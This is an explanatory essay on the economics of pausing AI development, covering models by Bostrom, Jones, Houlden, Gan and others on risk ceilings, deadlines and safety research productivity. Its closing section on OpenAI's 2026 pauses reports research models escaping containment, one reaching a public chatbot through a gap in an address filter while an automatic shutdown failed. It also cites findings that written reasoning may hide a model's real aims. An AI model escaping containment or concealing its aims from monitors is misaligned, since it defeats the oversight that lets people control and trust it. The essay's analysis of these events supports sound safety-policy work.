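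When the benefit is life itself, it is less clear who counts as worse off. If the worse off are those with the fewest years left, old people get priority and the launch should come sooner. If they are those who will have the shortest lives in total, people aged about 80 get priority in rich countries, because younger people can expect decades of medical progress. This also means the launch should come sooner. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the pattern harder to work out.

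Bostrom describes a "full cup" view that would make the best wait significantly longer. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age adds little. Young people then have the most to lose from a failed launch, and old people have little to gain from a successful one. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which a successful superintelligence could remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want more time, but not that they would accept a one-in-five chance that their grandchildren would die to get it.

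Bostrom does not calculate how much giving priority to the worse-off would change the launch date. The argument also assumes that the new medicine would reach the sick and the poor, and he leaves out most questions about who would share in the benefits. A poor person in a country that could not obtain the treatments would bear the full risk of the launch and might gain very little.

### Growth against extinction

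In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) weighs AI's danger first against wealth, then against longer lives. He imagines a planner who acts for the whole population and chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction.

People value their lives more as they get richer, so at some point further growth is no longer worth the risk. In the model, this happens when the ratio of the value of a year of life to a year's consumption reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, or about six times the average person's yearly consumption of about $40,000. The planner therefore runs the AI until the ratio rises from 6 to 10.

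How much richer people must become first depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. γ measures this curvature of utility, as it did for extra years of life in Bostrom's model. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and consumption must grow 55-fold for the ratio to rise from 6 to 10. If γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, and the ratio rises much faster.

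| Curvature of utility (γ) | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the planner doesn't switch the AI on in any of these cases, because growth divided by risk is then 5 and a year of American life is already worth more than that. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the table is useful mainly for showing how much depends on γ. Planners who agree that AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk could still choose to run it for 40 years or for less than three.

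In a second model, the planner must either adopt AI permanently, with a one-time risk of extinction at the start, or never use it. The table gives the highest risk the planner should accept. The last two columns cover an economic singularity, an extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
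|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a γ of 3, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 2.6%, because wellbeing soon nears its ceiling. Longer lives have a much larger effect. If AI halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk rises to more than 25%. Extinction and ordinary mortality both affect a person's chance of staying alive, so a lower death rate directly offsets extinction risk, and this gain does not shrink as people get richer.

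This helps explain why Bostrom's break-even figure is so high. If we put his 1,400-year lives into Jones's formula, with a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, the highest acceptable risk rises from 30% to about 50%. Most of the remaining gap to Bostrom's 97% comes from Jones's discount rate of 1% a year, which gives little weight to life centuries from now.

In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about the distant future is more cautious if AI brings only wealth, but less cautious if AI also lengthens lives. When Jones discounts the future less, the acceptable risk of an AI that brings infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, with a γ of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too.

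That result, which looks like the reverse of *Astronomical Waste*, depends on the choice being between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Never adopting it would leave every later generation with shorter lives. A planner who could wait thirty years would keep nearly all of the long-term benefit and could use the time to lower the risk. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while people can still make AI safer, though his model leaves that possibility out. He also notes that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. The reader objected to the same equivalence in Bostrom's footnote. Jones writes that many people disagree with it, and that their view could lead to lower limits on risk.

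Someone who rejects a long pause out of concern for people now alive may still have a strong reason to fund safety research. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much to invest in making it safer. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with research that does little to reduce it. Jones has to guess, however, how effective the spending would be.

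### Adding a pause to Jones's model

Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds the missing option of waiting. He also lets the economy grow by 2% a year when AI is off, which makes switching it on less attractive. In one case, this growth alone shortens the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15.

Houlden then tests a six-month pause before the planner deploys an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. He assumes research during the pause lowers the yearly risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or research achieves the larger reduction. In the most favourable case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%. In the cases where it is not worthwhile, people lose more from six months without rapid growth than they gain in safety, and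 the loss is around 0.4%.

Finally, he lets the planner choose the length of the pause while research lowers the yearly risk by 10% or 20% a year. In his original results, some cases justified long pauses, including a 5-year pause that cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6% and a 13-year pause that cut it to 0.27%. But in cases where extra consumption lost its value quickly, it was best not to pause at all.

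In August 2025, Houlden added a correction because the code had found local optima instead of global ones. A local optimum is better than any similar choice, but a very different choice may be better still. A short pause can be worse than no pause while a much longer one is better than either, and a program that tries only small changes will then stop at zero. The corrected code gave non-zero pauses in some of these cases.

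In those cases the answer to whether to pause at all changed from no to yes, although the economic assumptions were the same. The wrong answer in the original table would have seemed plausible, because a planner who gains little from extra consumption uses the AI only briefly and so seems to have little reason to make it safer first. Before using such a result, a government should have someone else program the model independently, as the reader who found the misprint in Bostrom's table did. It should also try a model with a different objective, because even correct code would give the wrong advice to people who care about something the planner ignores. Houlden himself warned against taking his numbers too literally.

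### When slowing down adds to the risk

Even people who care only about humanity's long-term survival can have a reason to prefer speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the danger of having a technology, which they call state risk, from the danger of introducing it. For example, the world faces some risk of nuclear war every year while it has nuclear weapons and no good way to prevent their use. If later technology would make the world safer, moving faster shortens the dangerous period. Stopping before then would leave the yearly risk in place forever, making an eventual catastrophe almost certain.

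Their second argument concerns wealth. As people become richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so a sensible government spends a growing share of income on safety. The yearly risk may then rise at first and later fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the similar curve economists use for pollution. In one simulation, the yearly risk is 0.1% today and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, mostly because people skip ten dangerous years.

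The danger of introducing a technology, which they call transition risk, works differently. If each new invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, inventing faster does not change the total risk. Stopping altogether is then safest. Moving faster can also raise or lower the total, depending on how the dangers of simultaneous inventions combine.

Bostrom and Binder both model superintelligence mainly as a transition risk, a single gamble at launch whose odds improve with research. The argument about state risk therefore does not count against a pause before launch. It applies more directly to a long pause at a level of AI that is already dangerous, such as one that helps people make biological weapons.

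It also assumes that all technology speeds up or slows down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on other technology, and speeding up the other technology enough reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. An AI pause tries to do the reverse by holding back the most capable systems while safety research continues. A moratorium that also stopped the experiments safety researchers need, or that slowed medicine and pandemic detection, would lose much of that advantage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour well-targeted measures against existential risk that do little to slow technological progress in general. A pause on the largest training runs could meet that standard if safety researchers kept their access to computing power and to the most capable existing models.

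## Can a rule be written before safety research has proved itself?

A law that slows AI development needs numbers, such as a minimum share of computing power for safety research or a maximum monthly risk. The right numbers depend on how productive safety research is, and legislators would have to choose them before anyone knows that. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because laws take time. One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposals for pacing American companies estimated that an enforceable rule would take four to six years, since Congress would have to pass a statute and an agency would then have to write regulations. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

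### Four rules for American companies

The AI Futures Project published the proposals in August 2026. They are meant mainly for the takeoff period, which runs from when AI can fully automate coding until it surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group is confident that the government should pace companies aggressively from roughly the start of that period, but its members disagree about whether it should already be doing so.

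The simplest of its four options is a full pause. Companies would have to use all their compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to serve customers with existing models, leaving none for training better ones. The group thinks the government could impose this with almost no preparation, and sees it as a stopgap until better rules are ready. Companies could still stockpile training data and find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

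A less drastic option is to make companies reserve minimum shares of their compute for certain uses. In the group's example, companies use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves no more than 5% for making models more capable. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because much of the work is both. The group would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay for all of the research and give the benefits to its competitors. However, companies might keep their most advanced methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to the most capable systems.

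Another option is a delay of perhaps nine months before companies may use a new model for AI research. Such a rule has little effect if AI improves gradually and a large effect if AI research starts to speed itself up, so people who doubt it will have less reason to object. One reader worried that companies would keep building more capable models without learning how they behave in real use, and thought it would be hard to define when training ends.

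The AI Futures Project would prefer a risk ceiling if a government could run it well. A risk ceiling is a legal cap on the hazard rate that AI development may create. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit such as 1% a month. A company could meet the limit by using safer designs, improving its monitoring or slowing down. But the scheme would fail if companies could persuade the assessors to give low estimates. A limit of 1% a month is also very loose by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

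The 1% comes from the group's example of three leading companies, in which regulation lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%. The example also assumes that takeoff would last 18 months at full speed and that the ceiling keeps the United States ahead of China. All these numbers are judgments, not estimates from data.

The group also relies on judgment for its catch-up time, the number of months a rival needs to reach a leader that has stopped. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. That is about twice Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months.

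### When a ceiling and a deadline are compatible

If a rival needs a year to catch up, a government that sets a risk ceiling will also want a deadline, to keep the ceiling from delaying development by more than that. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) finds that a government can promise both only if it can rule out very low productivity in safety research.

Gan models a laboratory that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, and total compute doubles every six months. Catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its hazard rate at any moment is

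(h + k × pace) × e<sup>−S</sup>.

Here h is the monthly danger of using a model of the current capability, and k is the danger of each further step in capability. They correspond to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's state risk and transition risk, and both rise as models improve. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of about 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one. Gan assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because AI that is still under control by then can help align its successors.

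No one has measured how productive safety research is, so Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that regulation could lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treated that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. For the pause to lower the risk that much, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan calls this value the fitted productivity and expresses other values as fractions of it.

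The ceiling in the main example is a hazard rate of 0.0492 a month for all three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety research, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, a rate at which catastrophe would have a 94% chance of happening within a month. The rest is arithmetic:

1. The final hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it about 5.8 times.
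2. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. Raising the safety share from 5% to 100% makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of all learning needs no dedicated compute and that extra compute has diminishing returns.
3. All the halvings together take at least 17.2 months.
4. The laboratory has 30 months, the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff plus the 12 months of delay that the deadline allows.

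At the fitted productivity, the safety research takes 17.2 months, which fits into the 30 months available. At half that productivity, it takes 34.4 months and no longer fits. The threshold is 17.2/30, or about 0.57 of the fitted productivity. Below that, no rule can keep both promises, whatever pauses and compute shares it sets, because the laboratory could not finish the research in time even if it did nothing else.

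Changing the ceiling has little effect on the result, because halving the ceiling requires only one more halving of the hazard. With the AI Futures Project's limit of 1% per company, the minimum research time rises from 17.2 months to 19.3 and the dividing line from 0.57 to 0.64. A shorter catch-up time matters more. With the six months that Scher and colleagues estimated, the laboratory would have 24 months instead of 30, and the dividing line would rise from 0.57 to 0.72.

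Assuming a catastrophe risk lower than 75% doesn't by itself remove the problem. Gan reran the example with full-speed catastrophe probabilities of 25%, 10% and 5%, lowered the ceiling along with the hazard, and got the same dividing line, 0.57, each time. The line depends on how far the final hazard exceeds the ceiling, so a lower estimate of the danger makes the two promises easier to keep only if the government leaves the ceiling unchanged.

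### Learning first, then catching up

The impossibility result does not show that a workable rule exists above 0.57, but Gan supplies one, called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months of the takeoff period, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research, and its models get no more capable. It then follows the full-speed path exactly, one year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it, instead of 50%, to keep the original pace. The remaining 87.5% goes to safety research.

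This rule meets both guarantees as long as productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. That is above the theoretical minimum, partly because the laboratory must use some compute for development, but mostly because training each stronger model adds danger. At full pace, this step hazard doubles the final hazard, so research has to halve the final hazard one more time. Nobody knows whether any rule would work when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value.

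Learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe at a productivity of 0.69 and a 2% chance at the fitted productivity. Customers receive nothing from the laboratory for 30 months. Gan estimates the cost at 13% of the value of the laboratory's services over five years. The cost is low because, at full speed, most of the five-year value comes in the later years, when compute is much more plentiful. If the takeoff period lasted 36 months instead of 18, the cost would be 43%.

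Better evidence about productivity would reduce this loss. A government that could rule out productivity below the fitted value could let the laboratory learn for 7.5 months and then give customers 39% of compute during the catch-up. The loss would fall to 4.1% of five-year services, but the chance of catastrophe would be 8% instead of 2%.

The laboratory learns from models at the start of the takeoff period, so the plan works only if that knowledge still protects people from much stronger models later. If half the knowledge became useless by then, learn-then-replay would need a productivity of 1.07, above the fitted value.

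Gan's results seem to conflict with Bostrom's case for a late pause. Gan tested a 12-month pause that moves compute from capabilities to safety research, and found that starting immediately is usually best, lowering the risk from 75% to 15%. This holds even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period. The best start moves to the tenth month only if half the early knowledge is also lost, and the later start then lowers the risk to 27% instead of 30%.

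The two recommendations are closer than they look. Gan's earliest pause begins when AI can already fully automate coding, so researchers would have far better systems to study than the ones Amodei compared to bacteria. Bostrom also assumes a much larger jump in productivity, from removing 10% of the risk a year to removing 70%. Bostrom counts the risk once, at launch, while in Gan's model it builds up during development, and a late pause cannot undo the risk already taken. Gan's ceiling on the hazard makes the timing stricter, because development at full speed passes it in the fourteenth month and any later pause comes too late to stay under it.

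### Certain dates or a certain hazard

If a rule fixes the share of compute that goes to capability research, models improve on the same schedule whether safety research is going well or badly, so the government knows the delay in advance but not the risk. A ceiling sets the maximum hazard, but the government doesn't know how long the delay will be, because the laboratory must wait until its safety research is good enough.

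Gan compared two rules. One fixes shares of 7.7% for capability research and 25% for safety research, and the other sets a ceiling of 0.0492 a month. Both delay development by a year at the fitted productivity. Gan rescales the hazard so that the chance of catastrophe without a rule is 75% in every row of the table.

| Safety productivity | Delay with fixed shares | Catastrophe probability with fixed shares | Delay with the ceiling | Catastrophe probability with the ceiling |
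|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 12 months | 16% | 12 months | 65% |
| Half as high | 12 months | 40% | 25 months | 82% |
| A quarter as high | 12 months | 60% | 52 months | 95% |

The ceiling does badly here even though it limits risk directly. Gan assumes that the laboratory develops at full speed until it reaches the limit, then slows just enough to stay there. It then takes the largest permitted risk every month for more than a year, and for several years if safety research is weak. At the fitted productivity, this leaves a 65% risk, compared with 2% for learn-then-replay under the same ceiling and deadline. A law that sets only a monthly limit therefore leaves most of the outcome to the company. Gan suggests that a budget for total hazard over the whole takeoff period would limit the probability of catastrophe more directly.

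Fixed shares can backfire too. If safety research achieved nothing, the shares in the table would only add state risk, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to about 80%.

The AI Futures Project prefers a ceiling to constant shares because it wants the extra time to come late in the takeoff period, when AI systems could themselves help with alignment. Constant shares gain most of their extra time early, a difference the table does not reflect. Gan tested this by comparing the rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works, allowing each rule a year of delay. Constant shares lowered the risk more in eight cases. The ceiling did better in the other two, where safety research became more productive as models improved or as compute grew. These are the conditions the AI Futures Project has in mind, so the choice between the rules depends partly on how much AI will help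 with safety research. But the laboratory in Gan's model can respond to the ceiling only by slowing down and moving compute, not by switching to a safer type of AI, so the comparison leaves out one of the group's main reasons for wanting a ceiling.

Compute for safety research can also come from customers instead of capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculated what happens if customers give up 11.5% of their services during the takeoff period. If the laboratory spends more of this compute early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts with a lower estimate. Models still arrive on their original dates, so a rival gains no time. The best of the tested rules that also slowed capability research lowered the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point, with customers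 giving up the same share of services.

The same paper's results are encouraging for legislators who must act early. Among rules with constant shares, choosing one before learning how safety research works led to only a small loss compared with choosing afterwards. But if safety research also makes models more capable, the government needs to know how large this side effect is, because it changes the loss under each rule.

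### Rules that change with the evidence

A government could also write a rule that it expects to revise. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who does not know whether a technology will turn out well or badly, and a company that may know more. In their model, people learn about the technology both by using it at a larger scale and by waiting, and scaling up is irreversible. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it keeps a large part of the gains or avoids part of the harm.

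Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. Below the cap, the company may do as it likes and pays no tax. They prove that no other policy has a better worst case, whatever the company knows privately and however willing it is to take risks.

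If the company has no private information and goes up to the limit, the result is the one the regulator would have chosen. A company that stays below the limit probably has a good reason, such as bad news that only it has seen. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, a danger that makes it hold back would make society hold back too. The regulator can therefore benefit from the company's private knowledge without having to extract it.

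Among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is also the only one that a regulator would never later want to replace. This helps when a company might otherwise bet on the government changing its mind. The quotas in an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), also tighten or loosen with the regulator's beliefs, but in that paper learning comes only from developing the technology.

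Koh and Sanguanmoo add safety research to their model by letting a dangerous technology become safe over time, more slowly if the company has already scaled it up. The same kind of limit remains best. But the result gives no number for the limit, and they leave open who should set it and how to enforce it. The result also doesn't remove the conflict between a ceiling and a deadline. If safety productivity turns out to be half the fitted value, then even if a government keeps revising its rule, Gan's ceiling will still take longer than the year its rival needs.

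An older model shows how slow learning by waiting can be. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider a technology that can spread to every sector of the economy but may have disastrous uses that nobody has discovered yet. If a disaster strikes, some sectors can't stop using the technology. In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, its danger takes 20 years on average to become apparent. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance slightly, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

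Sectors should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. At 3.8%, it takes almost 60. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because the damage it could do grows with its capabilities, and because a short delay sacrifices little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future. When possible damages are small, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

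Both timetables assume that people learn at the same rate however widely they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the conclusion tends to reverse if people learn from use, because faster adoption then reveals harms sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can undo it. This argument applies to harms that a society can notice and correct, such as misinformation or damage to students' learning, but not to an irreversible loss of control, because the first clear evidence of that could be the catastrophe itself.

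### Has anyone measured safety productivity?

Gan states that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard of catastrophe. The nearest substitutes are studies that compare the behaviour of older and newer models, and their results conflict. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests nine families of models on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model's rate of misaligned behaviour was lower in five families and higher in four. The largest increases were 23 percentage points for xAI's Grok and 15 for OpenAI's GPT, both too large to be explained by chance. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) is more encouraging. It compares model generations from four companies on undesirable traits, such as giving in to users who claim authority, and the newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons.

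Neither result can fill the gap in Gan's model. Both concern behaviour in tests, and a model that behaves better in a test may still be more dangerous if it is also more capable. Neither study recorded how much safety research went into each new generation, so nobody can work out what a month of it achieved. A useful study would measure how much a known amount of research reduces serious failures, then test whether the same methods still work on the next, stronger model. The measurement would not have to be precise, because a government considering learn-then-replay needs only good evidence that productivity is above 0.69 times Gan's fitted value.

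That standard may be demanding. At Gan's fitted productivity, a year of research at the usual 5% share of compute removes 64% of later hazard. In Bostrom's main example, a year of research removes 10% of the risk. That is roughly a tenth of Gan's rate and far too slow for a government to keep both promises under any rule. Bostrom's only rate as fast as Gan's is the 70% a year he assumes for the burst of progress once AGI exists. The comparison is rough because Bostrom's percentages apply to a single probability at launch and Gan's to a hazard rate. Still, a government that finds Bostrom's slower rates plausible cannot promise this ceiling within a one-year delay. It would have to accept a higher ceiling or find more time, for example through an agreement with its rivals.

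### Obedient laboratories and a passive rival

Even with a good measurement, Gan's model of ceilings and deadlines would differ from real policy in other ways. It assumes that the laboratory follows whatever rule the government sets and that the regulator knows the true hazard. A real company could describe capability research as safety research, or dispute the assessors' estimates.

Compute also keeps growing under every rule. It grows 32-fold during the 30 months of learn-then-replay, even though the laboratory serves no customers in that time, and Gan does not explain who would pay for it. If investors refused to fund this growth, the laboratory would need a larger share of its compute to catch up, leaving less for safety research.

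The model represents the rival only as the 12-month deadline. The rival therefore cannot respond to the leader's pause, whether by speeding up or by slowing down because the leader's caution has persuaded it that the danger is real. Gan studies agreements between countries in a separate paper. In another, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a race among laboratories determines the pace of development, so a regulator can no longer simply choose it.

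## What changes when nobody controls the timing?

A well-known result in economics shows that when nobody can choose the pace, getting as close as possible to the ideal waiting time isn't necessarily the best policy. If waiting nine years would be best but only two are available, governments may be right to take the two, but they can't assume so.

### The theory of the second best

Economists describe the conditions under which an economy would do as well as possible, such as every price equaling the cost of making one more unit. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one of these conditions can't be met, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best course, and meeting more of them may be worse than meeting fewer. Their result, called the theory of the second best, holds because the best setting for each choice depends on the others. If one is fixed at the wrong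 setting, the rest usually have to change to compensate.

Suppose only one company makes a chemical, and no law can stop it from polluting a river. Its monopoly leads it to make too little of the chemical, because scarcity keeps the price high, but this is partly offset by its incentive to make too much, because it doesn't pay for the damage. If a regulator breaks up the monopoly and leaves the pollution alone, output rises and the river gets dirtier. People may end up worse off, or better off if the pollution is mild. The theorem doesn't determine which, so the effect of a partial remedy has to be calculated separately.

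In Bostrom's basic timing model, a pause that is too short is still better than none. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, every extra year up to 9.4 raises life expectancy. But the model assumes that whoever launches superintelligence after the pause is as careful as whoever paused. A less careful developer might take the lead during the pause, in which case even a short pause could do harm.

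A 9.4-year wait is still better than an immediate launch as long as the new developer's risk is below about 38%, twice the expected 19%. After a five-year wait, the expected risk is 30% and the limit is 44%. After one year, the expected risk is 45% and the limit is 49%, so a risk less than a tenth higher than expected would cancel the whole benefit. A short pause therefore leaves little room for the new developer to be more dangerous than expected, though it also gives a careless rival less time to take over.

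Some policies would probably slow AI a little even though nobody designed them as a pause. Bostrom mentions restrictions on chip exports, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers. He thinks it would be useful to know whether this effect counts for or against them.

### Fourteen ways to backfire

Bostrom names his discussion of real policy after the theory and lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. They fall roughly into five groups.

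| Group | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Displacement | Work continues in secret or in less cooperative countries, or moves into the military through an exemption for national security. |
| Conflict | Countries race harder, cheat on an agreement or fight over accusations of cheating; a recession makes people more hostile to one another; some campaigners turn violent; AI companies close ranks against safety researchers. |
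| Bad rules | Companies do the paperwork without reducing the danger; a pause comes too early and people refuse a later one; warnings go unheeded, no disaster follows, and the people who gave them lose credibility. |
| Accumulation | Better chips and algorithms pile up and cause a sudden jump when the pause ends; the world stays exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced. |
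| Permanence | A temporary pause never ends, or the system built to enforce it pushes the world towards totalitarian rule. |

Even a failed campaign for a pause can alert governments to the strategic value of AI, radicalise some of its supporters or provoke the industry. But Bostrom notes that it might also bring benefits, such as more money for safety research as an easier alternative to a pause, and more serious preparation for AGI.

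He calls the failures "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities. To use the list, a government would have to estimate how much more likely a pause makes each failure. Countries may compete over AI and build it into their armed forces whether or not anyone pauses, so only the additional competition and military use that a pause causes count against it.

### Who pauses, and how it ends

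Bostrom compares three forms of pause, which expose their users to different parts of this list.

| Form | Who must act | How it ends | Failures it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| A front-runner spends its lead | One company | A competitor catches up | The pause is too short, or the competitor is less careful |
| A government moratorium | One country's government | The government lifts it | Empty rules, work moving abroad or into the military, a leader using AI to seize power, a pause that lasts too long |
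| An international prohibition | Every country able to build frontier AI | The members lift it, or it breaks down | Secret programmes, conflict over cheating, oppressive enforcement, a permanent ban |

A front-runner's pause avoids most of the list because it needs no new authority. It can also last longer than the lead if the evidence of danger persuades the next company to stop too. In a close race, the leader has little time to pause before others catch up, and Bostrom thinks it is unclear who is ahead now.

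Bostrom expects a moratorium to be easier to lift if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it follows a mass movement against AI, because such a movement could make the idea of superintelligence unacceptable. A government could instead allow development once a system meets safety standards. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory, but that the standards would be hard to write precisely enough.

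An international prohibition with no exemptions could prevent the shift into military work that a national moratorium encourages, but only with effective inspection. Loose enforcement would leave development to the states that refuse to join and the members that cheat. Enforcement strict enough to prevent this would leave nowhere for development to continue, so a mistaken ban could last indefinitely, and the enforcers would hold a great deal of power. Bostrom sees more promise in a smaller agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, if the two countries were level when dangerous systems were close. Inspectors could check that the biggest data centres were idle.

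The length of the pause therefore largely determines who has to act. A company with a lead of a few months could perhaps pause for the 3.6 months that cover the first burst of safety progress in Bostrom's late-pause model, but not for the 1.3 years that was optimal with a starting risk of 50%. A nine-year pause would require a near-global agreement, which could fail in the ways listed in the last row of the table.

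### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

The nearest real example of a front-runner's pause is OpenAI, which has twice stopped part of its own training. It announced the first stop on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). One reason was the July incident, whose victims included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at that level, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

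For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. When the company published the announcement, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and much of the work on Astra was waiting for more secure computing environments. Smaller training runs went ahead.

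OpenAI used the time to isolate risky work more strictly from the internet and its other systems, and to extend automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It relies partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed to research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims.

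The second pause followed another escape on 20 September. A research model was practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. It contacted a public chatbot through a gap in the filter for internet addresses. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

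OpenAI first halted that run, then all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before restarting, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and test the system further by attacking it themselves, according to the incident report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with more alignment work. Customers noticed nothing because ChatGPT and the public API kept running, as the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

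Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the suspension at 11 days, counting from the escape, so the wider pause may have been slightly shorter. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, the company was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

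These cases show that a leading company can stop some of its most valuable work at short notice and start it again. These pauses were manageable because each began with a specific event, and in September the company could check whether it had met its conditions for ending the pause. It would be much harder to write such conditions for a pause meant to last until superintelligence is safe.

The pauses' effect on safety is also hard to judge. The September escape came about a month after OpenAI had described its new barriers between risky work and the internet. The monitoring did detect the escape, which is some improvement, but nobody could use these events to calculate a yearly rate of safety progress for Bostrom's formula.

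The two cases are weak evidence about longer or compulsory pauses. A few weeks give rivals little time to catch up and chips little time to improve. OpenAI chose to stop, so it had no reason to evade the pause, and no regulator had to detect evasion. There is also little sign that rivals stopped in response. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic paused non-essential training in the same period, but describes this as a response to escapes by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI later said that pausing had hurt its competitive position and argued that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If a few weeks did enough harm for OpenAI to mention it, a company would probably pause for a year only if its rivals stopped too.

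### How likely can failure be before a pause does harm?

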